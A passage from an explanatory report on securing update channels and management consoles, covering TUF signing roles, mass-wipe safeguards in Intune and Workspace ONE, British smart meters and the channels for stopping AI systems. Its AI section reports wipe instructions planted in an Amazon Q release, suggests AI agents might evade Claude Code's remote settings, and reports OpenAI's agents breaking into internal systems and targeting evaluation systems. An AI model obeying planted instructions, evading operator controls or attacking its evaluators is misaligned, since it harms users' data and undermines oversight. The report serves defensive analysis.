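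Two builds will also match if the source code was already malicious, so comparing them would have caught the backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates only if the attackers had added it during the build. The comparison does not catch a harmful component from another supplier either, so SolarWinds scans outside components and keeps its own approved copies. These details come from SolarWinds, which was trying to win back its customers' trust at the time.

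### Splitting the signing keys

After a clean build, the vendor still has to sign the software, and many update systems have relied on a single key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how attackers got into the signing systems of two versions of Linux, Red Hat and Fedora, in 2008. The attackers signed altered copies of a remote-login program with Red Hat's key. Red Hat believed that the key had stayed in its protective hardware, but it had no secure way to tell customers' computers to stop trusting the signed files. Fedora sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the attackers might have stolen.

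Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to survive such a theft. It divides the authority to approve an update among four roles with separate keys, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* now calls timestamp, snapshot, targets and root. A device looking for an update proceeds as follows:

1. It downloads a small timestamp file, which contains the fingerprint of the current snapshot file. The timestamp expires quickly, so an attacker can't keep showing the device an old one.
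2. It downloads the snapshot file, which lists the current version of the targets file, so an attacker can't combine files from different releases.
3. It downloads the targets file, which gives the size and fingerprint of each update.
4. It downloads the update and compares it with that fingerprint.

At each step, the device also checks the signatures. The root file lists the valid keys for each role and the number of signatures required, so the vendor can replace a stolen key by publishing a new root file.

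The timestamp and snapshot keys can stay on a connected server that signs automatically. TUF's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises vendors to keep the root and targets keys offline. The table shows what a thief can do with each set of keys, assuming the thief can also answer devices' requests for updates and has enough keys to produce the required number of signatures.

| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do |
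|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until the files signed with other keys expire |
| Targets | Nothing without the other keys |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates for a time and combine files from different releases |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Deliver malicious updates |
| Root | Replace all the other keys and deliver malicious updates |

Someone who breaks into the update server and takes both online keys can therefore delay updates but can't send out a wiper without also stealing offline targets keys. Suppose there are three offline targets keys, two must sign, and each has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), compared with 5% for a single key. If the vendor keeps all three in the same safe, the thefts are not independent and most of this advantage disappears.

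The TUF project lists several early adopters. The monitoring company Datadog announced in 2019 that it was using TUF, and in 2020 the Python programming community accepted a proposal to add TUF to its public software library. Uptane, a variant for cars, became an industry standard in 2019.

Yet none of the large attacks on device fleets since 2017 is known to have depended on a stolen update-signing key. Kaseya's attackers did not alter the company's releases, and SolarWinds itself signed SUNBURST. TUF would not have prevented that, because Samuel and colleagues assume that the vendor's internal processes are secure. The keyholders would have signed the infected update like any other. It would help if each keyholder first built the software independently and refused to sign when the results differed, but this is much more work than approving a finished file.

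### What the law requires

European law is making some of this advice mandatory. NIS2, a directive that EU member states had to write into national law by 17 October 2024, covers many kinds of organisation, including MSPs. These organisations must manage their security risks, warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Many countries missed the deadline, so the duties began at different times.

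Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has occurred, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). The Act's main requirements, which cover a product's design, development and maintenance, take effect on 11 December 2027 (Business Quarter, 2026; Tsai, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

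The reporting duty would have done little for Kaseya's customers. Kaseya had known about the login flaw for almost three months, but no attacker is known to have exploited it before 2 July 2021, so the 24-hour reporting period would have started on the day of the attack. The 2027 rules are more relevant to keeping attackers out because they cover how a vendor designs and repairs its product before anyone attacks it.

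The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set similar deadlines for MSPs. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, and the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. In *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), NCC Group expected it to become law in early 2027. Townsend's *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that late amendments would also let ministers restrict technology suppliers they consider risky.

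Under the bill, once an MSP has sent its full incident report, it would have to identify the customers it has probably harmed, notify them and keep them informed. This could make a real difference, since Okta's customers waited two months to hear about the break-in at Sitel. It would not have helped during the attack on Stryker, which was over in three hours.

Notifications also give attackers a new pretext for phishing, because a genuine warning may tell customers to change their passwords, just as a phishing email would. Exclaimer, which sells email software, found that 46% of 1,000 British adults surveyed had questioned whether a message was genuine. It recommends that companies agree on a trusted channel with their customers before an incident. Exclaimer has a commercial interest, but the advice is sensible for an MSP whose clients are used to following its instructions.

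### The account that has to exist

Someone must still be able to issue commands, or the management plane is useless. The company deliberately lets an administrator wipe a phone when using the right security key on the right computer during an approved period. An administrator who takes a bribe, acts out of anger or is deceived about the reason for the command will still pass every login check. Login checks also won't stop an intruder who takes over the session after the administrator has passed them.

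Strict rules can also lock out the people who need to stop an attack, for example if a security key breaks or the colleague who has to approve a request is asleep. Microsoft therefore tells companies to define an emergency procedure for bypassing the normal approval, and to review every change made that way afterwards. The review may identify misuse of the procedure only after devices have been wiped.

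## Limiting the damage a captured console can do

An attacker with a valid administrator account can pass every login check, but the console may still hold back some commands or send them to only part of the fleet. Devices can also refuse commands. These controls slow an attack or limit how many devices it can reach, so the operator loses fewer devices before locking the attacker out.

The value of these controls depends mainly on who can switch them off. If the captured account can disable a control, it offers little protection, because the attacker can turn it off before starting. It will still catch honest mistakes and may stop a careless or hurried attacker. But the attackers at Stryker reportedly had a Global Administrator account, which can change almost any setting in a Microsoft tenant. A company therefore has to check whether such an account could remove each control.

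### Limits on which devices an account may command

In Intune, a company can label its devices with "scope tags", for instance by region, and give an administrator a role that works only on devices with a certain tag. If a company divided 80,000 devices equally among 16 regions, an attacker with one regional account could wipe 5,000 of them. Microsoft advises companies to test that administrators can't affect anything outside their scope. But an attacker who can edit roles can remove these limits.

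A boundary is much stronger if no setting in the console can change it. The attackers who broke into Viasat's servers in Turin wiped its consumer modems but not those of its aviation and government customers, probably because the servers could not send commands to that second group, however much control the attackers had. This is the best evidence from any of the incidents that limiting a console's authority works, although Viasat had divided its network for business reasons, not to defend against wipers.

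Narrow roles slow down urgent work when the right person is away. If an employee of the Paris office loses a laptop in Tokyo, the Tokyo help desk can't erase it, and the administrators in Paris may be asleep. Companies tend to solve this by giving a few people wider rights, and attackers then look for those people.

### Approval by a second administrator

Intune's Multi Admin Approval requires two accounts for a dangerous command. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, a company first creates an access policy for a type of change and names a group of approvers. When an administrator then asks to wipe a phone and gives a written reason, Intune holds the request until someone in the approver group approves it from a different account. The first administrator then has to return and select "Complete" before Intune sends the command.

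Administrators, including Global Administrators, can't approve their own requests, even if they belong to the approver group. The policy covers commands sent through Intune's programming interface as well as its web pages, which matters because the Stryker attackers probably used a script.

CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* also gives instructions for using the feature. It is unclear whether Stryker had switched it on before the attack.

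Each policy protects one type of change. The policy for device actions covers wiping a device, deleting it and "retiring" it, which removes it from management. Windows scripts and apps need separate policies, so a company that protects only the wipe command leaves attackers free to do similar damage with a script.

In an online discussion hosted by Microsoft (2026) shortly after the Stryker attack, an Intune user pointed out that there was also no policy covering Autopilot reset, which returns a Windows PC to a clean state. The user thought resetting PCs in bulk could do as much damage as wiping them. A Microsoft employee thanked the user for the feedback but did not promise a change.

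The control also checks only for two accounts, and one person could control both. A Global Administrator can create accounts and normally controls group membership, so an attacker with that role might be able to supply the second approver. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring approval for changes to roles and to the access policies themselves. They also need to prevent the accounts that the approver group is supposed to check from changing the group's membership.

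If a company requires approval for role changes before giving its approvers the right role, though, nobody can approve the change that would give it to them. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy, wait three to five minutes and set up the roles again. Companies need a workaround like this, but it could also help an intruder. If the company has protected its access policies too, deleting one should need a second approval.

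An approver may also be deceived or inattentive. Someone who approves 50 routine requests a day will not study each one closely. In spring 2026, Microsoft (2026) began previewing an AI agent that assesses the risk of Windows scripts and shows its recommendation next to the request. This may help approvers who can't read code, but it may also encourage approvers to accept the recommendation without looking at the script.

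The delay can be long because Intune does not notify approvers about new requests. Microsoft advises administrators to contact approvers directly about urgent ones. A request expires after three days without action. If an employee loses a phone on Friday evening and nobody calls an approver, the request to wipe it could expire on Monday with company data still on the phone. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it was looking into notifications.

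### Caps on mass wipes

An administrator who handles lost phones might wipe a few devices a day, so hundreds of wipes within a minute are suspicious whoever sends them. Workspace ONE, from Microsoft's competitor Omnissa, can use this difference to stop mass wipes automatically.

Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) gives the example of a company that allows up to 10 wipes in 20 minutes. If an administrator or an automated process exceeds this threshold, the system holds all further wipes and deletions and emails the administrators the company has chosen. They can review the command log, then approve or reject the commands on hold. The count restarts when they unlock the system.

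At the rate reported for Stryker, attackers would have reached this threshold in less than two seconds and wiped about 10 devices instead of nearly 80,000. Attackers who knew the threshold could stay just below it, but they would wipe only 30 devices an hour, or 90 in the three hours the attack lasted. Wiping all 80,000 would take 111 days.

These figures hold only if the attacker can't change the threshold. In Workspace ONE, an administrator with sufficient rights at the top level of the organisation can raise it or unlock the system, and several standard administrator roles can open the log of held wipes. An attacker with the highest privileges could therefore probably remove the threshold first or approve the held wipes. The emails might still alert someone, unless the attacker had also changed the addresses.

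A cap on wipes does not limit other ways of damaging a device. Omnissa also caps the removal of business apps in the same way (*Protect your devices from the App Removal Commands*, 2026), but neither cap covers the installation of new software, which could include a wiper. Omnissa can also require a PIN or a written reason before certain actions. The PIN might stop an intruder who has stolen only an administrator's session. Requiring a written reason would stop hardly anyone, though it may make an honest administrator reconsider.

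Microsoft does not seem to have added a comparable cap to Intune in 2026, and one does not appear in its mid-year list of planned features, which Microsoft describes as incomplete. Intune's limit of 100 devices applies per bulk action, not per hour, so an attacker can keep sending new batches. A redesigned device page, which Microsoft began previewing in spring 2026, asks for confirmation before destructive actions. This helps prevent mistaken clicks but does not stop an attacker, who will just confirm.

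Other changes in 2026 made Intune faster and extended its reach. In September, Microsoft (2026) started using push notifications so that Windows computers would receive changes to certain apps sooner. In November, Microsoft (2026) let administrators assign a Windows script to a built-in group containing all devices. Both changes save administrators time, and the second also lets them exclude selected groups. But the changes would also help an attacker with an administrator's account act faster and reach more devices.

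A cap also delays legitimate mass wipes. A school that resets 2,000 tablets at the end of the year would exceed the threshold almost immediately, and someone would have to review the held commands. The hold can also delay an unrelated wipe of a stolen phone. An intruder could trigger the hold deliberately to protect a phone that an accomplice had stolen, although this would draw attention to the intruder. The cap would also hold up a legitimate emergency stop for many devices.

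The safest cap would be one that no customer account could raise quickly. For example, a vendor could wait two days before applying a higher threshold and tell several people at the company about the request. The school could request the higher threshold in advance, while an attacker would have to stay undetected for two days.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout sends a change to a small group of devices first and to larger groups later if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted staged rollouts for its rule files after the 2024 outage. Microsoft uses them for monthly updates to Intune itself. It tests each update internally, installs it in a few data centres, and then expands worldwide over several days to a week. Microsoft can pause the rollout if it notices a problem.

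Suppose Stryker's console had sent each command to 1% of devices at first, to a total of 10% after an hour, and to the rest after two hours. If the company had taken 78 minutes to lock the attackers out, it would have lost at most 8,000 devices instead of about 34,700.

Staging works less well for wipes than for updates. When a computer goes silent after an update, something has probably gone wrong, but a successful wipe also silences the computer, whether or not the wipe was legitimate. Someone therefore has to check with the owner or the help desk.

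Attackers can also delay the damage until the last group in a staged rollout has received their code. The Kaseya attackers used a timer for a similar purpose. SUNBURST stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days, so it would have caused no visible trouble during a one-week rollout.

Every staged system needs a faster route for urgent security patches, because a flaw that criminals are already exploiting can do a lot of harm in a week. If one administrator can choose that route, an attacker with the administrator's account can choose it too. Customers can't speed up Microsoft's own rollout, so an attacker can't use a captured customer account to bypass its stages. But the customer's administrators can send their own scripts to the whole fleet at once.

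### Time to cancel

A console could also delay dangerous commands so that another administrator has time to cancel them. Unlike a cap, this would protect even the first device. With a one-hour delay, the first wipes at Stryker would have begun at about 6:00 UTC instead of 5:00, and the company could have saved every device by cancelling the commands before then. But someone would have had to notice the commands at 1 a.m. in Michigan and have an account that the attackers had not disabled.

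Administrators do not always have even this chance. In December 2025 an Intune user complained to Microsoft that administrators could not revoke a mistaken wipe command for an offline device. A Microsoft employee called this a great request and recommended Multi Admin Approval, which can prevent a mistaken wipe but does not recall one already sent (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft has gone further with the accounts in its login service, Entra. A deleted account normally stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, but an administrator can permanently delete it sooner, after which Microsoft's backup service can't restore it. Hard Deletion Protection, which Microsoft documented in November 2026, blocks permanent deletion for the first seven days after an account enters the bin. A company has to select the accounts in advance, up to 20 at a time. The feature also covers certain groups and applications.

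Redmond (2026) explains in *Hard Deletion Protection for Entra ID Directory Objects* that once a company has switched the protection on for an account, nobody there can switch it off. An intruder with a Global Administrator account therefore can't shorten the seven days by changing a setting. Most of the other controls lack this property. Redmond considers the protection a solid feature but criticises its auditing.

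Microsoft Entra's safeguard delays permanent account deletion by seven days, but it does not cover device wipes. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* that it also doesn't prevent the initial deletion, which can lock employees out and interrupt services that depend on the account. After a week an intruder could delete the account permanently, so the company has to regain control before then. The delay causes little inconvenience, because companies seldom need to erase an account permanently within a week.

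The same rule would not suit remote wipes, because a thief would have seven days to read a stolen phone. A vendor could instead allow a few immediate wipes each day and delay the rest, without letting any customer account shorten the delay. Customers could still wipe a lost phone immediately, and a mass wipe would be slow enough to cancel.

### Devices that refuse a command

A device can enforce its own rules, whatever the console sends. The attackers who locked Australian iPhones in 2014 had full control of the owners' Apple accounts but could not replace a passcode an owner had already set. An Android work profile limits an employer's console in a similar way.

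Security software can provide a similar safeguard, as Sophos's protection against mass encryption reportedly did in the Kaseya attack. This safeguard also depends on who can change its settings. If the management agent can turn it off, it is of little use once attackers control the agent.

Some devices perhaps should not accept remote wipes. The Intune user who wanted to revoke wipes also mentioned devices that "should never be wiped", and a hospital might include the computers in its operating theatres among them. The block must be enforced by a part of the device that the management agent can't modify, because an attacker who can install software can erase the device without a wipe command. The hospital also could not remotely erase such a computer after a theft, but this matters less for a machine bolted to a wall than for a laptop.

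### Protected recovery images

Other devices keep a second copy of their software from which they can repair themselves. To survive a wiper like AcidRain, the copy has to be in memory that the running system can't overwrite. It could be small, because a modem needs only enough software to reach its operator and download a signed replacement. Many of the KA-SAT modems could not receive repairs over the satellite link after the attack, and a protected copy might have spared Viasat many of the nearly 30,000 replacement modems it shipped.

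The copy uses some memory and becomes outdated. If the operator can't change it, it may still have a security flaw that the main software no longer has. If the operator can change it remotely, so can someone who has captured the console, unless each new version also needs a signature from a key kept offline.

Recovery tools that run through the management console are unreliable while intruders control it. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft was previewing a way for Intune administrators to repair Windows computers remotely even if they could not start. This would have been valuable after the CrowdStrike outage, but Stryker could not have relied on it while intruders controlled its Intune console.

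In spring 2026 Microsoft also let companies use Intune to set a recovery-mode password on Macs, so that employees could not reinstall the system to escape management. An attacker who captured the console could perhaps view or change that password and make repairs harder.

### British smart meters

Many British homes have an electricity meter with a switch that the supplier can open remotely to cut off the power. Secure Meters, a manufacturer, warns that disconnecting many meters could destabilise the grid and lead to blackouts. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If an average home uses 0.3 kilowatts, switching off five million homes would suddenly remove 1.5 gigawatts of demand, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. An attacker could then shock the grid again by switching them all back on at once.

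The government classified the smart meter system as critical national infrastructure, and the intelligence agency GCHQ helped design its security. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports that a parliamentary committee found GCHQ's involvement reassuring but wanted the government to do more to convince the public. Anyone who wants to make significant changes to the system must first pass vetting. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, also sets requirements for certifying the meters. NCSC's *Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021) describes secure control of the supply as part of a meter's primary purpose.

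Most suppliers must send commands to homes through the Data Communications Company (DCC), which runs the network between suppliers and meters. *Controlling Smart Meters* lists seven kinds of user, including electricity suppliers, gas suppliers and the companies that run the local grid, and each kind may use only certain commands. The DCC sends the more important commands back to the company that requested them for a final check before they go to the meter.

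The check works because neither side can complete a critical command alone. Under the technical standard for these messages, the Great Britain Companion Specification, the DCC translates the supplier's request into a form the meter can read and sends it back. The supplier confirms that the translation matches the original request and signs it with its secret key. The DCC then adds an authentication code, and the meter checks both the signature and the code before it acts. An attacker who captured the DCC could not forge a supplier's signature, and one who captured a supplier would still have to go through the DCC.

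The second attacker is more worrying, because the DCC would normally pass on a correctly signed command and the largest suppliers serve millions of homes. The Smart Energy Code, the rulebook for the system, therefore also limits the volume of commands. Suppliers set thresholds for how many critical commands of each type they expect to send in a given period, and the DCC sets its own. The DCC quarantines commands that exceed these thresholds until the supplier confirms they are genuine. An intruder at the supplier might be able to confirm false commands or raise the supplier's threshold, but could not change the DCC's.

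If the threshold for disconnections were 1,000 a day, for example, an attacker who stayed below it could remove only about 0.3 megawatts of demand, too little to affect the grid. The real thresholds do not seem to be public, and if they were published, attackers could use them to work out how much they could do without triggering the quarantine. DCC carries more than 40 million messages a day and uses software to look for unusual activity, with operations centres staffed around the clock.

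No well-documented case exists of an attacker trying to disconnect British homes this way, so these safeguards have not been tested against the kind of attack they were built for. They also add steps to legitimate work. A supplier that had disconnected thousands of customers by mistake might exceed a threshold while reconnecting them, and the customers would have to wait while the supplier confirmed the commands.

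The division of authority has one exception. NCSC's *Smart Metering Communications Hub* (2026) notes that suppliers may communicate directly with some meters, such as those of business customers, and that a supplier that does so takes over the DCC's role as intermediary. An attacker who captured that supplier would not have to get past a second organisation, so the safety of those meters depends on how well the supplier separates its supplier and intermediary roles internally.

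## The channels that stop and update AI systems

An operator can stop an AI system at the servers that run the model, in the program that acts on the model's output, in a robot, or at the chips. Different companies hold these controls. Most of the controls are ordinary management planes, built for settings, support and updates, that could also serve as stop channels.

Only some of the channels in the table are known to have failed. An outsider got malicious instructions into an official release of an AI coding tool, and researchers have gained access to whole fleets of robots. For the other channels, the risk is inferred from their design and from attacks on similar consoles.

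| Channel | Who holds it | What it can do | Reach | Evidence of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | The developer, sometimes under government orders | Withdraw a model or cut off a customer | Everyone who uses the model through the developer | Inferred |
| Remote settings for AI agent software | The customer's administrators, through the developer's servers | Forbid actions, run commands, prevent the program from starting | One organisation's users | Inferred |
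| Updates to AI agent software | The developer | Replace the program | Potentially every installation | Attacked in 2025 |
| Robots' cloud and remote-access services | Usually the manufacturer | Watch or control robots, depending on the model | Often the whole fleet | Researchers gained access |
| Connected vehicles | The carmaker or fleet operator | Update vehicles or take them out of service | Potentially the whole fleet | Inferred |
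| AI chips | The data centre's owner | Stop work or cut the power | The owner's chips | Inferred |

### Withdrawing a hosted model

Most people use the strongest AI models over the internet, and the models run on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can therefore stop a model without needing any customer's device to carry out a command. It can cancel a single account or API key, or withdraw the model from everyone.

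At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. That day, the company withdrew both models from all customers but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the withdrawal as recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

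Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, GovCon Wire reported. It could cut off access to a particular model, but could not limit the cutoff to the people the order covered. Viasat had also not known who depended on its modems. In both cases, not knowing enough about its users made it harder for the operator to predict or limit the effects of an outage.

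The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It thought the order was unjustified but complied because of who sent it, much as a managed phone obeys a wipe command. Unlike a phone, the company could object in public and negotiate.

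According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June and that customers would regain access the next day. A group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before.

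The stop did not affect customers' computers, so they had nothing to repair. But they lost a tool without warning, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

This channel reaches only the copies that the developer or its partners host. It can't stop a stolen copy, or a copy that someone downloaded after the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

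There is no well-documented case of an outsider using a developer's controls to withdraw a model. Such an intruder could cause an outage as wide as the one in June, but probably a much shorter one, because the developer could switch the model back on after removing the intruder. The intruder could also be an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into some of the company's internal systems and targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

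### Remote settings for AI agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are AI agents that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's own computer. The model usually runs elsewhere, but the program that carries out its instructions runs on that computer. Employers want to limit what the program may do, so Anthropic and OpenAI let administrators control its settings from a web console.

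In Claude Code, the customer's "Owners", the top administrators of its account, control this console. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that they can block certain commands, prevent users from bypassing permission checks, and have a script run after every file edit. Each copy of Claude Code fetches the settings at startup and then every hour.

Suppose 10,000 of a company's programmers have Claude Code open, and each copy checks for new settings once an hour, with the checks spread evenly. A change would reach about 167 programmers a minute, compared with the 444 devices a minute reported at Stryker. If an intruder made the change and an Owner reversed it after 15 minutes, about three-quarters of the programmers would never receive it. But a legitimate emergency instruction would spread just as slowly, and some settings take effect only when the user restarts the program.

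Anthropic does not yet support separate settings for separate groups, so every change goes to all the organisation's users. Owners can check a new policy on a test machine, but they can't try it on 1% of users first. Codex allows different rules for different groups, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. An administrator could use this to introduce a change in stages, but an intruder with the administrator's rights could skip the stages.

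Claude Code has a safeguard that Stryker's laptops and phones lacked. If new settings would run commands on the computer or weaken certain protections, the user sees a description and has to approve them, and the program closes if the user refuses. An intruder who took over an Owner's account would therefore also need each programmer to approve such settings, though employees may well approve whatever seems to come from their own company.

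The dialog can't appear in unattended jobs or in some sessions inside other programs, such as a code editor's chat panel, so the new settings apply for that run without approval. Owners can also send Claude written instructions, which need no approval because they are text for the model to read rather than commands for the computer to run. That distinction is sensible for ordinary software but less clear-cut for an AI agent, which can turn a sentence into a series of commands. The program still checks Claude's permissions when Claude acts on the instructions.

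These consoles are rather weak stop channels. An administrator can stop Claude Code from starting unless its version falls within a set range, but Anthropic describes the remote settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the employer doesn't otherwise manage, a user can get around these settings without administrator rights. An AI agent with the same rights as the user might be able to do so too, though this is an inference.

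The Owners' settings also don't reach some sessions. Claude Code does not fetch them if the user has set it to reach the model through certain other cloud providers. They also don't reach an automated job that is signed in with a key from a separate account. A company could therefore believe it had restricted all its AI agents when it had missed the unattended ones.

Both products normally keep working if they can't reach the settings server. Claude Code uses the last settings it received, or none if it has never received any. Codex uses a saved copy if it has a valid one, and otherwise continues without the central rules. This lets programmers keep working when the network fails, but it also lets someone who can block the connection keep a new restriction from arriving.

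Anthropic lets Owners instead require Claude Code to fetch fresh settings before it starts. This makes the restriction much harder to avoid by accident, but if the settings server failed, nobody at the company could start the program. An attacker could also disable Claude Code by cutting the connection to that server, without taking control of the console.

For stronger control, Anthropic recommends delivering the settings through MDM, where the operating system can prevent users from changing them. This would put the AI agents under the same kind of console that the Stryker attackers took over. A company that wants to halt the agents quickly may do better to cut off their access to the model, since the program on the laptop needs the model to determine its next action.

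### Updates, and Amazon's Q

The developer controls the update channel. By default, the standard version of Claude Code downloads new releases in the background and runs them the next time it starts, according to Anthropic. Customers can turn this off or choose a "stable" channel, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with serious faults. The delay protects them from a bad release only if someone notices the problem within that week, and the SUNBURST malware stayed inactive for longer than that.

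Anthropic signs a list of fingerprints for each release, but a signature doesn't protect against code inserted before signing, as happened at SolarWinds. In July 2025, an outsider got code into an official release of an Amazon AI tool.

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that runs as an extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. On 13 July, the outsider added instructions to the extension's public source code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the instructions were for the assistant to return the computer to a nearly new state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then published the instructions in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

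The hacker told 404 Media that they only had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers are supposed to review. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the hacker put the code into the project using an access token in the system that built the extension. The token had more rights than it needed, and the code then went into the release automatically. Both accounts could be true if the hacker obtained the token through the pull request.

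According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the extension had nearly a million installs in total, which is only a rough upper limit for the spread of the bad version. AWS's bulletin gives no figure for version 1.84.0.

AWS said that the malicious code had reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error. 404 Media also judged the risk of wiped computers to be low. The hacker claimed to have wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and said that the same access could have done much more damage. Deliberate or not, the error was in the hacker's own code, so it was not a check by Amazon that protected customers.

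Amazon withdrew the release and replaced it with version 1.85.0, at first without announcing it, according to Tom's Hardware. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, ten days after the hacker had changed the source code. Withdrawing the release prevented new installations but left the code on computers that already had it, so AWS told customers to update, including anyone using a modified copy of the extension.

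The hacker wrote the destructive part as a plain English instruction for the assistant to turn into commands, whereas the M.E.Doc attackers had to write a wiper. A malware scanner has less to recognise in such an instruction than in a known wiper. The assistant could also have used any access the programmer had given it, so the damage might have spread from a laptop to the company's cloud servers.

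On the other hand, a wiper does the same thing on every computer, while an AI model might have refused, asked for confirmation or deleted only some of the files. Because of the syntax error, nobody learned how Q would have responded. The incident is good evidence that an outsider can capture an AI tool's update channel, but weak evidence of how much damage this attack could have done.

### Robots that share a key

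Many home and garden robots stay connected to their manufacturer's servers so owners can control them from a phone. The server should check both that a user has logged in and that the robot belongs to that user, but several manufacturers got the second check wrong.

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to study how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. The servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Azdoufal could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

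The phone apps for Yarbo's garden robots contained a built-in password that was the same for every user and every robot, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. The password gave access to live data from all the company's robots worldwide. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026) warned in June that an attacker could potentially send the robots commands as well.

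Removing the shared password from the apps would not be enough. Yarbo's servers did not limit each user to their own robots, so one stolen customer password could still give access to the whole fleet, according to *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An ordinary customer's account therefore had almost as much reach as the manufacturer's own console. In the earlier attacks on management planes, the intruders had to find an administrator or a privileged server.

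The security company IOActive (2026) describes a test in which researchers used a tool called CAI, starting with one robot lawnmower whose password was the same across its fleet. The tool then moved on to the manufacturer's server, which still had its default administrator password, found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them. IOActive thought a team would have needed days to work out the same route in 2017.

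In 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote-access service in the Unitree Go1, a Chinese robot dog, that owners did not know about. All three versions had it, including one sold to research institutions for $8,500, according to CyberInsider. In comments published by SecurityWeek, the researchers warned that anyone with the right API key could control every robot dog on the service's network and look through its cameras.

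AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from a group of security researchers, calls the service a backdoor and reports that a known working key has since been revoked. It encourages owners to remove the service anyway, because other working keys may exist. The public evidence shows what the service could do, but not why Unitree installed it or whether anyone misused it. A manufacturer might want remote access for support, but owners can't protect or monitor a channel they don't know about.

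A second Unitree flaw, disclosed in September 2025, involved the Bluetooth connection used to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Several models, including humanoid robots, accepted the same built-in keys, which Makris had published in July. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the attack as the first known major public exploit of a commercial humanoid robot. Bluetooth has a short range, so an attacker would have to start near a robot, unlike someone who captures a cloud server. But the infection could then spread from robot to robot, and Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* mentions "physical botnets" formed in this way.

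In all these robot cases, researchers or a curious owner found the weakness, and none of the reports describes an attacker disabling a fleet. The access was real, but it is less certain what an attacker could have done with it. Azdoufal reportedly had access mostly to cameras and data, which is useful for spying, while IOActive had access to commands. Recorded Future advises businesses that rely on robots to plan how to keep working if they have to take the whole fleet offline.

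Cars and driverless taxis have similar channels, because their makers and operators update them remotely and need a way to take a faulty vehicle out of service. The findings about robots suggest what could go wrong, but they don't show that any carmaker has made the same mistakes. A sudden stop would also be more dangerous for a car on a motorway than for a robot in a living room, so a safe stop command has to bring the vehicle to a suitable place first.

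### Chips

The owner of a data centre can stop the AI chips inside it by ending the jobs running on them or cutting the power. Once a chip has been sold, its maker and the government that allowed the export generally have no comparable control. Some US lawmakers want to know where exported chips are, mainly because smugglers have been getting them into China.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The draft would not require chips to have an off switch.

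One proposed way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known position. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggled chip can delay its answer, but it can't make itself appear closer than it is. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but a slow answer may only mean that the network is congested.

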